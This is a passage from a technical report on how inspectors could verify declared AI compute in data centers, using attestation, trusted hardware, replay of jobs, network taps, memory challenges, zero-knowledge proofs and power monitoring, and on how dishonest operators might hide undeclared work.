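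None of these studies measured how much confidential mode slows communication between servers. Servers in a training cluster usually send data directly from GPU memory to a network card. Confidential mode blocks this on Blackwell, so the data must go from the GPU to the CPU, across the network to another CPU, and then to the other GPU. At the speeds Yin and Wang measured, moving ten gigabytes off a B300 would take about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.2. How much this would slow a full training run depends on how often the servers exchange data and whether they can keep computing while doing so.

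For an honest operator with 10,000 GPUs, a 12% loss of throughput is equivalent to losing 1,200 GPUs. A dishonest operator could also use the range of estimates to hide work. Suppose it claims that protection reduces its throughput by 30%, but tunes its software until the loss is only 10%. The job then takes seven-ninths of the declared time, leaving the GPUs free for the other 22%. To catch this, an inspector could time a sample of the job using the operator's own software. Closer inspection is harder in confidential mode, because NVIDIA disables detailed GPU profiling and some timers to prevent leaks.

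### One declaration for 1,250 servers

A declaration for the whole Blackwell cluster would have to join a combined report from each server, covering its processor and eight GPUs. Existing attestation tools could supply the pieces:

1. The inspector sends one random number to the cluster. Each server hashes it with its own server number to make a nonce, so the inspector has only one number to track per round.
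2. Each server returns its combined report, which contains a public key. A coordinator program, which the inspector has also checked through attestation, compares the reports with the reference values and the list of declared chips.
3. The coordinator makes a list with one row per server, giving its device numbers, measurements, public key and role in the job. It then signs the list.
4. Every server receives the list and refuses training traffic from any machine whose key is not on it.

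Without the last step, the list would show only that 1,250 healthy servers exist, and they could sit idle while other machines did the training. The servers could check one another directly, but that would involve 780,625 pairs, whereas each server has to check the coordinator's signature only once. The measured training program would also have to encrypt and authenticate traffic between servers. NVIDIA notes that its protection for confidential containers, a way to package programs, does not cover network security outside the protected area.

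One server without a valid report affects some claims more than others. If 1,249 of the 1,250 reports are valid, the inspector can still account for 99.92% of the declared GPU-hours. But the remaining server's results enter the all-reduce and affect all the weights, so the inspector can't be sure that the operator trained only on the declared data.

At the assumed failure rate, the operator would replace about 100 servers during a 90-day run. Each change should produce a new version of the list, linked by hash to the previous version as the workload certificates are. The inspector and operator would also have to agree on rules for several situations:

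- **Joining:** A replacement must be on the list of declared chips and pass a fresh check before the coordinator gives it the run's network key.
- **Restarting:** After a failure, training resumes from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights. The list should include the checkpoint's hash, and the resumed job must load weights with the same hash. Otherwise an operator could stage a failure and swap in weights that it trained elsewhere.
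- **Leaving:** The coordinator should change the network key when a server leaves, and the operator should declare where the server went. Otherwise "repair" could become an excuse for moving working GPUs to another job.
- **Updating:** If a manufacturer fixes a security flaw during the run, the inspector must decide how long to accept the old firmware. The operator will probably want to update a few servers at a time, so two sets of reference values would be valid for a while.

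Rubin may need a stricter rule for repairs. CRN Asia reports that NVIDIA advertises "zero downtime" maintenance for the new racks. If technicians can replace a part while a rack is running, the rack's startup report may no longer match its hardware, so the coordinator should require a new report after every repair.

The time needed to repeat these checks is unknown. Confidential.ai's researchers did not measure attestation or startup time. Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so each round would take 1,250 requests. If each request took two seconds, a round would last about 42 minutes if the coordinator checked one server at a time, or much less if it sent many requests at once.

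## Who has to be trusted: chip makers, key holders and the operator

Even if a coordinator collected 1,250 valid server reports on time, the inspector would still have to trust the companies that designed and manufactured the chips and certified their keys. The inspector would also have to trust that nobody had tampered with the machines, which the operator is better placed to do than anyone else.

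### What the inspector takes on trust

| What the inspector relies on | Who controls it | What a dishonest party could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Intel, AMD or NVIDIA | Build in a way around the isolation |
| Factory and shipping | The chip maker, its contractors and suppliers | Alter chips before they arrive |
| Signing keys and certificates | The chip maker | Sign reports for software that never ran |
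| Firmware | The chip maker | Record false measurements |
| Attestation service and reference data | The chip maker, a cloud company or the inspector | Pass a machine that should fail |

An inspector can check software by reading the source code and compiling it independently. Hardware has no similar check, which Gloria Z considers the biggest problem with using these chips in governance. Outsiders cannot see how a vendor designs and manufactures its chips, and if the vendor let one auditor into the factory, everyone else would have to trust that auditor. Gu and colleagues call NVIDIA's GPU protection system proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect.

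One company often controls several rows of the table. Intel designs the processor, writes the TDX module and certifies each processor's key. Through an online service, it also issues the list of revoked certificates and the reference identity of the Quoting Enclave, the program that signs reports. Intel also runs an attestation service, which it extended in April 2025 to some virtual machines on Google Cloud. Intel's *What's New* describes this service as an independent verifier. The service is independent of Google, but its signature gives no added assurance to an inspector who distrusts Intel.

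An inspector that runs the attestation checks itself, as RFC 9334 allows, does not have to trust an attestation service, but its program would still need Intel's certificates, revocation list and reference data. In a security review of TDX, Google advises customers that they can delegate the checks but must take responsibility for the decision.

### How a certifying key can vouch for software that never ran

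An attestation report is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer's certificate for the key that signed it. Suppose a dishonest employee with access to the manufacturer's certifying key creates a new key pair on a laptop and certifies it as belonging to a processor. The laptop can then sign a report containing the approved boot measurement from the sample certificate, 7c1e, and any nonce the inspector sends. The inspector would find a valid signature, a certificate chain ending at the right root, a fresh nonce and a matching measurement, even though no processor ran the approved software.

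Gloria Z points out that someone who obtains a single chip's private key can also forge reports without having the chip. That forger can impersonate only that chip, and the manufacturer can revoke its certificate. Someone who controls the certifying key can impersonate any number of chips, and the inspector would have to rely on the same manufacturer to revoke the certificates.

An inspector could record every processor's public key on the day of installation and reject any key that appears later. This would catch the laptop, but it might not catch Intel. CENSUS warned that Intel's certificate service can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, so Intel would not need a new key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a survey by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, suggests that AMD almost certainly keeps similar material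 for its own processors, though it calls this part of the argument speculative.

Because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American companies, an agreement between the United States and China would raise different problems for each side. Chinese inspectors checking an American data center would rely on keys that the American government might be able to obtain, so they could not rule out forged evidence of compliance. If American inspectors checked a Chinese data center, China might fear a forged report showing a violation, or a hidden way into its machines. Forging a report takes only a key, but according to the survey, reading protected data would take both the vendor's keys and control of the systems around the machine.

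The survey's example of legal pressure is the national security letter, a U.S. government demand for records that bars the recipient from disclosing it. More than 11,000 were issued in 2023. By law, these letters cover only certain customer and financial records, so they probably could not be used to obtain a signing key, but a government would have other ways to get one.

Gloria Z suggests spreading trust over several parties by involving more keys. For example, the inspector could require each chip to have a certificate from its maker and another from a body in the rival country, so a forger would need help from both. Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest that the parties watch the chips' manufacture and each publish a list of the chips' public keys, which third parties could check for differences. But watching would not help if the manufacturer had secretly kept copies of the private keys.

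A physically unclonable function derives a chip's key from tiny manufacturing variations in the chip, so the factory never has to install one. Gloria Z thinks some trust in whoever supplies the keys is unavoidable without this technique. Even with it, someone must record which public key belongs to which chip, and the inspector must trust that the circuit doesn't leak the key.

### Why two chip makers do not check each other

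The processor and the GPU have separate keys from separate companies, and Intel describes their trusted execution environments as independent. The inspector still needs both Intel and NVIDIA to be honest, because the two chips' reports cover different things and an honest report from one would not make up for a false report from the other.

According to NVIDIA's account in ACM Queue, the GPU connects to the processor through an encrypted session with the driver, which runs inside the processor's trusted execution environment. Only the processor's attestation report can identify that driver.

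If the processor's protections fail, the GPU's report may be accurate about the GPU but reveal nothing about who is sending it work. If only the GPU's protections fail, the inspector still knows which program loaded, but someone might be able to read or alter the program's calculations on the GPU.

The measured program can link the processor's report to the GPU's by including a hash of the GPU's evidence in the data that the processor signs. The operator then can't swap in a different GPU report without being detected. The link is only as trustworthy as the processor's signature, and it shows that the program received the GPU's report, not that the GPU is in the same building. To confirm the GPU's location, the inspector needs the list of declared chips and some way of checking where they are.

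### Physical access is outside the guarantee

In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server can undermine its attestation. SecurityWeek reports that GPU attestation fails too, because NVIDIA uses the CPU's confidential virtual machine as its trust anchor. Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (October 28, 2025) that the research did not change its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. In a fuller explanation, Intel wrote that it did not plan to list the related findings in the standard public catalogue of security flaws, because it had already stated the limits of its memory encryption in 2021.

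Intel (2026) sets out those limits in a technical paper. Its newer server processors have two modes for protecting memory, and the second adds a short check value to each block of data:

| Protection for memory | Against software attack, either mode | Against physical attack, standard mode | Against physical attack, added check value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
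| Detecting altered data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Detecting old data put back in place | Yes | No | No |

Encryption keeps data secret from someone who sees the encrypted version once, but not from someone who can watch it change, as an operator can every day on its own servers.

The vendors assume that whoever runs the infrastructure will not attack the hardware. That suits a hospital renting a server from a reputable cloud company, but even there, ordinary attestation cannot show the customer that a trustworthy operator controls the machine. *Proof of Cloud* (2025), an academic design for confidential virtual machines, starts from this problem. In a declared data center, the operator employs the guards and technicians and can take as long as it likes to attack the hardware.

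An attack would still be risky for the operator. The Ritual survey points out that a physical attack on a well-run data center involves a chain of people who know about it. The operator's own guards would not stop it, but its staff could report it. An operator with 1,250 servers would need either a large team or a few people working for a long time to carry out the attack.

### What vendors have changed since

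Intel recommends the mode with the added check value as extra protection against some physical attacks. The mode is available on Intel's fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors. The check values take up memory otherwise used for error correction, which makes the server less reliable. An inspector would have to require the operator to turn the mode on, and even then the mode would not detect old data put back in memory.

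On the day of Intel's announcement, AMD also declared physical attacks out of scope and said it planned no mitigations. According to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company did release fixes for a different flaw, reported later, in several families of server processors in December 2025. It offered them as an additional layer of defense and still considers the flaw outside its guarantees because the attack requires physical access. An inspector can therefore require the fixed firmware, but AMD doesn't promise that it will keep out an attacker with access to the machine.

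Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsement lets a company sign a statement that it controls a particular processor. The scheme is voluntary, and Intel had not released the tools for it when the survey appeared in 2026. According to the survey, an attestation report from Google's Intel-based virtual machines carried no Google signature showing that the machine was in a Google building. Microsoft's Azure provides such a signature, but the processor's launch measurement covers Microsoft's own software layer instead of the customer's operating system. Amazon's Nitro system relies on Amazon for both the hardware and the signature. The author concludes that customers of all three end up trusting the cloud company.

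In June 2026, Help Net Security's *DigiCert brings independent trust validation to confidential computing environments* reported that DigiCert, a company that issues certificates for websites, would independently certify systems on Google Cloud after a year of joint work. The announcement does not explain how DigiCert would inspect the hardware or the buildings. DigiCert is also an American company, and its signature would supplement the chip makers' keys, not replace them.

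*Proof of Cloud* and Intel's endorsement would both help a hospital confirm that its server is in a reputable company's data center. But an inspector already knows whose data center it is, and the owner is the one under suspicion. A signed statement that the operator controls a processor is useful for the list of declared chips, but it is no evidence that the operator hasn't tampered with the processor.

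Such endorsements would be more trustworthy if an AI developer rented its chips from a cloud company, because the cloud company would control the building and the developer could not tamper with the servers without the cloud company's help. But the largest cloud companies have invested billions of dollars in leading AI developers, so an inspector may not consider them neutral.

### Guards, seals and sealed boxes

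An inspector that doesn't trust the operator alone with the machines can have someone else watch them. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) suggest adapting the tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock cameras used to monitor nuclear materials. They acknowledge that some Cold War seals can apparently be broken, but think it would be difficult to tamper with a large share of a data center's chips without anyone noticing.

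Spot checks work better when the operator has to alter more servers to cheat. Suppose inspectors open 30 of the 1,250 servers at random and always recognize tampering. If the operator has altered 100 servers, the inspectors have a 92% chance of finding at least one. If it has altered only 13, about 1% of the total, the chance is 27%, and they would have to open about 256 servers to raise it to 95%. Those 13 servers could still exceed the strict threshold in MIRI's draft treaty within months.

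Repairs give the operator a legitimate reason to open the machines, so an inspector or a joint team would have to watch each of the daily replacements.

Sealed enclosures would reduce the need for guards. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one reacts, for example by erasing its keys or permanently disabling the chip. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for checking what an operator did in the past. Guarantees about future use require a tamper-responsive enclosure, because an operator that no longer cared about being caught could otherwise remove the monitoring and keep using the chips.

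Manufacturers have sealed small security chips this way for decades. When Petrie and Aarne wrote, only four products had the highest rating for physical protection under the American FIPS 140 standard, all from IBM or Private Machines. An AI chip is harder to seal because it can give off 1,200 watts of heat. An air-cooled enclosure needs openings, and a liquid-cooled one usually needs pipes through its wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest covering the openings with metal foam that lets air through but blocks a straight path to the chip, or keeping the coolant in a closed loop that passes its heat through the wall.

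Larger enclosures are quicker to design but contain more parts that can break. A rack of 72 GPUs holds nine groups of eight. If each group failed as often as the eight-GPU servers in the earlier example, once every three years, the sealed rack would have a failure about every four months. The manufacturer could include spare GPUs and leave the broken ones in place. This works better when every GPU connects through central switches than when chips connect in a grid, as Google's own AI chips do, because a failed chip in a grid disrupts the routes between the others.

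Petrie and Aarne expect that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available, and they find it hard to estimate the resources needed per device. For an inspector, that figure matters more than whether an attack is possible. If a skilled team needed a month to open one enclosure undetected, it would need more than eight years to open 100.

### A small processor with an open design

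Petrie and Aarne propose monitoring an AI chip with a separate device instead of relying on the chip to report on itself. Their design, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), places a small "guarantee processor" inside a secure enclosure with the chip. In the most robust version, all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through this processor, so the inspector does not need to trust the chip's internal workings. The processor checks locally that the agreed rules are being followed and signs a certificate, while the model and data stay where they are.

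A small processor is easier to audit than a whole GPU, and its maker could publish the design without revealing the secrets of a commercial AI chip. Petrie and Aarne list three ways to look for backdoors. Inspectors could scan random chips and compare them with the published design. The designers could use programmable chips, whose regular structure makes physical irregularities easier to spot. Or each device could contain three guarantee processors from different manufacturers that run the same instructions and vote on the result. Voting would protect against one dishonest manufacturer, but not against two that answer to the same government.

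OpenTitan and Caliptra publish open designs for a chip's root of trust. Gloria Z says companies have put some open designs into commercial products such as Chromebooks. She was pessimistic about open chips until she saw companies supporting these projects. But the rest of a GPU can stay closed even if its root of trust is open, and the factory is still hard for outsiders to examine. A published design also does not determine who installs and certifies the keys.

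Time is the main difficulty. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the hardware to all leading AI chips would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain in frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers started in January 2027, the new chips would replace the older ones between late 2030 and late 2034. Petrie and Aarne had hoped for large-scale deployment by 2027. A faster option is to replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the cluster, because other companies can make these cards and they already handle traffic between servers. Traffic that stays inside the server does not pass through the card, though the card may be able to read the GPU's memory directly.

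Operators would also have to accept the cost. As a rough guide, Petrie and Aarne consider an added cost of 1 to 2% tolerable in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulations require it, and 20% with strong support from national leaders.

### Whether to seek a chip that both sides trust

Gloria Z argues for making the hardware auditable. Cryptographic standards and the Linux kernel became open because many parties that distrusted one another depended on them, and she expects security hardware to become open for the same reason. She thinks trusted execution environments have many known weaknesses, but that these can be fixed through years of adversarial testing. She admits that nobody has a settled design for removing the dependence on vendors' keys.

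The opposing view is that rival states should stop looking for a chip they both trust, mainly because there is no accepted way to prove that a finished chip contains no backdoor. Researchers have demonstrated malicious changes that leave a chip's visible layout the same, so a scan that matches the published design does not rule out a backdoor. Each side can still trust a simple machine that it has built or bought for itself.

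Under this approach, the two sides' machines would do the same check separately. For example, to check whether a stored model matches an approved hash, the operator and the inspector each supply a computer that reads the model in a sealed room and computes its hash. If the hashes match, the answer leaves the room. The operator also receives a copy of everything the inspector's computer sends out, so it can check that no weights are leaving with the answer. The only equipment both sides have to trust is simple enough to take apart, such as an optical splitter, which duplicates a light signal and contains no computing logic.

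Comparing the answers of two computers, one for each side, doesn't depend on a manufacturer's keys and could use equipment already on sale. It can replace attestation only if the computers have something to check, which in the fullest proposals means data from network taps and reruns of sampled jobs. The computers also have to produce identical answers when neither has been tampered with, which is easy for a hash but harder for AI calculations, whose results can vary slightly between machines. A mismatch doesn't show which side is at fault, and two computers with parts from the same supplier could share a backdoor. Both sides would still have to guard the room where the computers are kept.

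The choice between open hardware and paired computers depends mostly on whether inspectors can ever confirm that a factory built the published design. If they can, open hardware would let every chip in a data center supply evidence continuously, whereas paired computers could check only samples. If they can't, an open design helps against mistakes but not against a hostile state. Either way, an agreement in the next few years could not wait for new chips.

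The dispute matters less when an American regulator inspects an American company, because the regulator has less reason to fear that its own government pressed the chip maker to forge reports. The operator would still have physical access to the chips. Petrie and Aarne think software in today's trusted execution environments may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would find it hard to hide a major effort to defeat the checks. Between rival states, they would use it only until more trusted hardware is developed, and they would add tamper evidence, other sensors and intelligence agencies that look for cheating.

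## Undeclared computation and evidence from outside the chip

Even if the chip makers are honest and nobody has opened a server, the inspector can't tell from the attestation reports whether the operator of the 10,000-GPU data center declared everything. A valid report covers only one deployment, which Gloria Z defines as one running instance of an inference program, with its filters and logs, on specific hardware. The report contains no information about a second program on the same chips or about the servers in the next room.

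The operator could run undeclared work by starting a second virtual machine, using an undeclared site, or running declared chips during hours it lists as idle. Baker and colleagues also warn that an operator could mix chips that produce workload certificates with chips that don't in one cluster.

### How little has to go missing

A hidden job using 1% of the data center, or 10¹⁷ operations per second, would reach the 10²⁴ operations of MIRI's strict threshold in 10⁷ seconds, about 116 days. The operator could get that 1% by diverting 100 whole GPUs or by using every GPU for about 14 minutes a day, though scattered minutes would be much harder to use for training.

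The data center can supply 240,000 GPU-hours a day, and the hidden job takes 2,400 of them. To rule it out, the inspector has to account for more than 99% of the capacity, including time when the GPUs are supposedly idle. In Dean and Larsen's hypothetical disclosure, 7% of the company's computing capacity sat idle. At that rate, the inspector would have 700 idle GPUs to check here.

Attested declarations give a lower limit on how much computation the chips did. To check that the declarations are complete, the inspector also needs an upper limit, which has to come from evidence outside the attestation reports.

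### Running declared jobs again

An inspector can check declared computation by replaying some of it. The inspector picks workload certificates at random. For each one, a sealed environment reruns the job from its stored inputs, code and weights and compares the results with the recorded ones. If the data center produces 30,000 certificates a day and 300 are false, a sample of 300 will include at least one false certificate about 95% of the time.

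Replay cannot find an undeclared job directly, because the job has no certificate to sample. It can help only indirectly, by showing how long declared jobs take and therefore whether they used the capacity attributed to them.

The comparison is simplest if the same inputs always give exactly the same outputs, which is called determinism. GPUs often lack it because they add numbers in varying order and round after each addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because 100.4 is rounded down each time. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100.8 is rounded up to 101. In a large model, a difference like this can eventually change a word in the answer, so the inspector cannot tell from a mismatch alone whether the operator cheated.

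Researchers have made more progress on this problem for inference than for training. In May 2026, the nonprofits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held a workshop on checking claims about AI development. According to the workshop's summary, *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), Roy Rinberg of Harvard University presented a prototype that overcomes the obstacles to repeating inference exactly.

How much determinism slows training depends on how the GPUs divide the work. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reported in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that determinism slowed the training of a seven-billion-weight Llama model by 1.6 to 8.2% on eight H100s. Each GPU in that test processed different examples. Developers of larger models also split individual layers across GPUs, and the available deterministic settings for this reduce the bandwidth between GPUs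 by 64 to 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose writing a replacement program.

Replaying a training step also requires the weights as they were at that step. For a model with 405 billion weights, each copy is about 810 gigabytes, so copies from the last 100 steps would fill about 81 terabytes. That is modest for a large cluster, but if any step in the run can be sampled, the operator must either keep every copy or be able to recompute the missing ones from occasional checkpoints.

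### Hashes from the network

A network tap copies the signal passing through a cable. An inspector who owns the taps on the links between servers gets a traffic record that doesn't depend on the operator's chips. Each tap can hash the messages and give the inspector only the hashes, so model weights and customers' data stay in the building.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues use the hashes to check training runs. The inspector picks a step and the operator reruns it, which must produce messages with the same hashes. Without the taps, an operator could invent a consistent set of records for a job that never ran. The method can also expose undeclared work, because the operator must explain any traffic that no declared job reproduces.

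Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the central open engineering problem is matching network traffic to the numbers in a training program. This is harder if the servers encrypt their traffic, as an attested cluster should, because the tap then records encrypted data and the replay has to reproduce the encryption too. The measured program would therefore have to keep its network keys for the inspection.

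Taps between servers also miss everything that happens inside a server, where GPUs exchange data over NVLink. In the 10,000-GPU data center, the taps might not detect a job that fits on one eight-GPU server. NVIDIA's Rubin racks join 72 GPUs, so a job of up to that size might go undetected. An inspector would need other evidence for those groups, and would have to confirm that no cable bypasses a tap.

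Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with network cards that hash the traffic and attest to their own firmware. The cards could work in existing clusters, but they protect less well than the inspector's own taps against an attacker who can alter firmware or interfere with the supply chain.

### Filling a GPU's memory

Hidden training needs somewhere to keep its model, so an inspector can test whether a GPU's memory is already full. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, propose a timed challenge:

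1. The inspector places a large block of random data in the GPU's memory. Random data can't be compressed to save space.
2. At an unpredictable moment, the inspector sends fresh random numbers.
3. The GPU uses them to compute a hash that reads the stored data in an unpredictable order.
4. The inspector checks the answer and the time it took.

A GPU reads its own memory much faster than the server's, so the answer arrives late if the operator has moved the block to server memory to make room for something else. The delay is roughly the amount of data divided by the speed of the link between the processor and the GPU. At the speeds that Yin and Wang measured on a B300, fetching 11 gigabytes would take 0.2 seconds normally and one second in confidential-computing mode, where encryption slows the link. The delay would therefore be easier to detect in that mode.

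This test works best on GPUs that the operator declares idle. If random data fills 70 gigabytes of a GPU's 80 gigabytes of memory, at most 10 gigabytes remain for hidden work. On a busy GPU, the random data would take up memory that the declared model needs.

Monfared and colleagues also designed puzzles that occupy a GPU's arithmetic units, because a GPU doing other work should solve them more slowly. They tried one on an NVIDIA T4, a much smaller chip than those in AI training clusters. The GPU took somewhat longer while also running a small language model, and longer still with a model that filled nine gigabytes of memory. Solving times for that puzzle vary widely by chance, so the inspector needs many samples. Running puzzles continuously also uses a lot of power.

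They describe the measurements as heuristic indicators, not proofs. The measurements can identify the type of GPU that answered from its characteristic rounding errors, but not the individual chip, so an identical GPU elsewhere could pass. Because of these rounding errors, an inspector who wants a replay to match exactly may also have to use the same type of GPU as the operator.

In a related method, a device proves that it has erased its memory. Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, made the first practical comparison of such methods and found them feasible, though slow devices may need several seconds. No method was best in every setting, and network speed mattered more than earlier theory had suggested. They studied small Internet of Things devices. If an inspector had to send 80 gigabytes of fresh data to each of 10,000 GPUs,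 each round would require sending 800 terabytes.

Mauricio Baker of RAND proposed at the AViD workshop that memory challenges or proofs of erasure could be the foundation for checking a whole data center. This approach would not require the operator to retrofit or replace its hardware.

### Proofs that need no trusted chip

A zero-knowledge proof is a short piece of data that shows a calculation is correct without revealing its secret inputs. The operator publishes a fingerprint of the model's weights. It can then attach to each answer a proof that those weights produced it from a given request. Anyone can check the proof in seconds or less, and its strength depends on mathematics instead of a manufacturer's signing key.

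Producing the proof takes the most computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, a November 2026 survey by Xia, Xu and Wang, reports that one system needs 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-weight model processed a prompt of 2,048 tokens. Another system takes two to four minutes to prove a single step of LoRA fine-tuning, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that ratio, proving even 1% of the steps in a run would take about ten times as much computing time as the run itself.

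These proofs take a lot of computing resources because most proof systems replace a GPU's rounded arithmetic with exact arithmetic on large whole numbers, and the proof must account for every intermediate value. Proving one fine-tuning step of a seven-billion-weight model allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The program fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because it handles one layer at a time.

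Speeds are improving. Xia and colleagues list a system called Attestable, whose vendor claims in a blog post that it runs a 31-billion-weight model at 53 tokens per second on one H100. If that is right, Attestable takes about a twentieth as long per token as the 803-second system, while running a larger model. No outside reviewers have checked the claim, and the two systems ran under different conditions.

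Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose proving only the training steps that an inspector picks. During the run, the GPUs would hash selected intermediate results, and the taps would hash the network traffic. The operator would later have to prove that a chosen step was consistent with both sets of hashes. They estimate that this would add 2 to 10% to the cost of training. An older estimate was that full proofs would make training about 500,000 times as expensive.

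The two figures measure different things because the lower one leaves out the overhead of producing the proofs. The lower figure is also an estimate for a system that does not exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about 36 months and list 13 open problems. The design does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or runs spread over several data centers, all of which matter for frontier models.

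Even a cheap proof would cover only the calculation the operator chose to prove. The rest of the machine's time would remain unexplained.

### A current probe on one GPU

Every calculation uses electricity, whichever program or virtual machine requested it. A sensor on the power cable can therefore detect work that is missing from the reports, and the inspector can own the sensor.

Researchers first tried teaching software to recognize training from labeled examples. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, November 2026) summarizes two such studies, one using electrical current and the other the GPU's own readings. The software identified training with 97 to 98% accuracy, but when the training was disguised, detection fell to between 43 and 88% in the hardest cases.

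Kimpson tried the opposite approach, training the software only on declared work and having it flag everything else. A current probe clamped to one of the supply cables of a single H200 recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU sat idle, served a small language model or trained it. Kimpson divided the recordings into five-second windows and gave the software 25 measures of how the current fluctuated in each.

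The method flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. Kimpson then ran it continuously, raising an alarm when it flagged three of five successive windows. It detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. The episodes lasted between five seconds and four minutes. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

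These results depend on an honest baseline. The inspector has to record the declared work on the operator's own GPU, and the method treats whatever runs during the recording as normal. Kimpson tested what happens when the recording is wrong.

Some mistakes in the baseline are obvious. When it contained only text generation, the monitor signaled an alarm during 99.97% of the GPU's idle time, so an inspector would notice and record the missing activity.

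Other mistakes produced no warning. The method uses one set of recordings to learn what normal work looks like and another to set the threshold for how unusual a window must be to count as suspicious. When idle time appeared only in the second set, the threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes, and it raised no alarms on declared work. Training mixed into either set had a similar effect. In one test, adding about 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute recording completely hid a particular kind of training.

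Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recording and spread it over several days, because a baseline from one session wrongly flagged 29% of the same work on other days. They should also test the monitor with known training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible. Ordinary training is too easy to recognize to be a good test. In the 90-second case, the compromised monitor still flagged almost all of it.

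An alarm means only that the GPU did something undeclared. The monitor also raised alarms on ordinary scientific calculations, which is correct if the operator did not declare them. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an investigation but does not by itself establish a violation. At one false alarm per 8.8 hours per GPU, 10,000 GPUs would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, more than inspectors could investigate by hand. The real rate is uncertain because the test was short and used one GPU and one small model. Kimpson also did not test the monitor against an operator that adjusts its methods to defeat it.

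### What total energy cannot rule out

In an earlier paper, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, first released in October, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) reached a much less encouraging answer to a different question. They asked how much hidden work a GPU could do without making its total energy use look wrong, assuming that the inspector has a perfect meter and knows how much declared work really ran.

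The difficulty is that an operation has no fixed energy cost. On an NVIDIA A100, a 16-bit operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the numbers involved. The inspector has to accept any total that honest work could have produced, and the uncertainty leaves room for other operations that cost as little as 0.51 picojoules. The largest amount of hidden work, as a fraction of what the chip could do in the whole period, is

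β = the smaller of [h × (2.19 − 1.10) ÷ 0.51 + 0.26] and [2 × (1 − h)]

where h is the share of the chip's capacity that declared work uses. The first expression is the limit set by energy, and the 0.26 comes from uncertainty about the power the chip uses when it isn't calculating. The second is the limit set by spare time, doubled because the A100 does 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. The two limits meet when h is 0.42, and β is then 1.16. In that worst case, the meter can't exclude more hidden operations than the chip could have performed at 16 bits in the entire period.

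The worst case may be unreachable, because it assumes everything favors the operator at once. In a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 0.41 of the chip's capacity in a run whose energy use matched that of an honest run. The true limit for this chip therefore lies between 0.41 and 1.16.

Additional knowledge reduces the limit, and each row here also assumes the rows above it:

| What the inspector knows or assumes | Most hidden work, as a share of the chip's capacity |
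|---|---|
| The declared work used 16-bit numbers | 1.16 |
| The energy the declared work needs, from running it again at the same clock speed | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as two language-model components they tested | 0.071 |
| The chip was warm and in use throughout | 0.059 |

No method of confirming the clock speed is ready, and without one the limit stays near 1 even if the inspector reruns the declared work. The last two rows depend on assumptions about the operator's behavior that an inspector would struggle to confirm. If 0.059 applied to all 10,000 GPUs, the meter could still miss up to 590 GPUs' worth of hidden work, almost six times the 1% that concerns the inspector. Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that their limit scales up this way.

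The electrical-current study and the energy analysis are compatible. The energy analysis uses only the total energy and assumes the operator can do anything physics allows. The current probe takes about 200,000 readings a second, and their pattern contains far more information about the type of work. But Kimpson tested the pattern against five fixed disguises, while the energy limit holds against any operator whose chip behaves like the A100s in the experiments. The 99.9% result is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that the probe would work against a determined state.

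### One meter for the whole building

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether one meter at the building's power supply could detect training, which would avoid putting a probe on each of 10,000 GPUs. Large training runs alternate between heavy calculation and lighter communication about once a second, which gives their power use a regular rhythm that inference lacks. The paper's detector uses a technique from sonar to follow the rhythm even as it speeds up or slows down.

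In simulations, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of readings, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter needed to take only two readings a second. A 1% false-alarm rate would give an inspector about three false alarms a day, so longer observation with a stricter rule is more practical. Against the best of eight evasion strategies, the detector caught at least 87% of runs over a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale training, that strategy forced the operator to use 93 to 267% more computing for equally good results.

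The simulations assume that the hidden run draws about 90% of the AI hardware's peak power. The simulated honest data center includes four small training runs, each drawing about 1.25%, that the detector is designed to ignore. The detector was therefore not meant to find the 1% diversion, though it might catch an operator that switched most of an inference data center to training. Other machines with a similar rhythm can also trigger it, and nobody has yet tested the method on a real data center's power supply.

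### What attestation and the outside checks add to each other

Monfared and colleagues intend their challenges as a complement to attestation, and the same is true of the other checks.

| Outside check | What it adds to attestation | What attestation adds to it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | A test that the declared program produces the declared results | The exact program, settings and weights to run again |
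| Network taps | A record of traffic that the operator's chips did not write | Evidence about declared programs inside a server, where taps record nothing |
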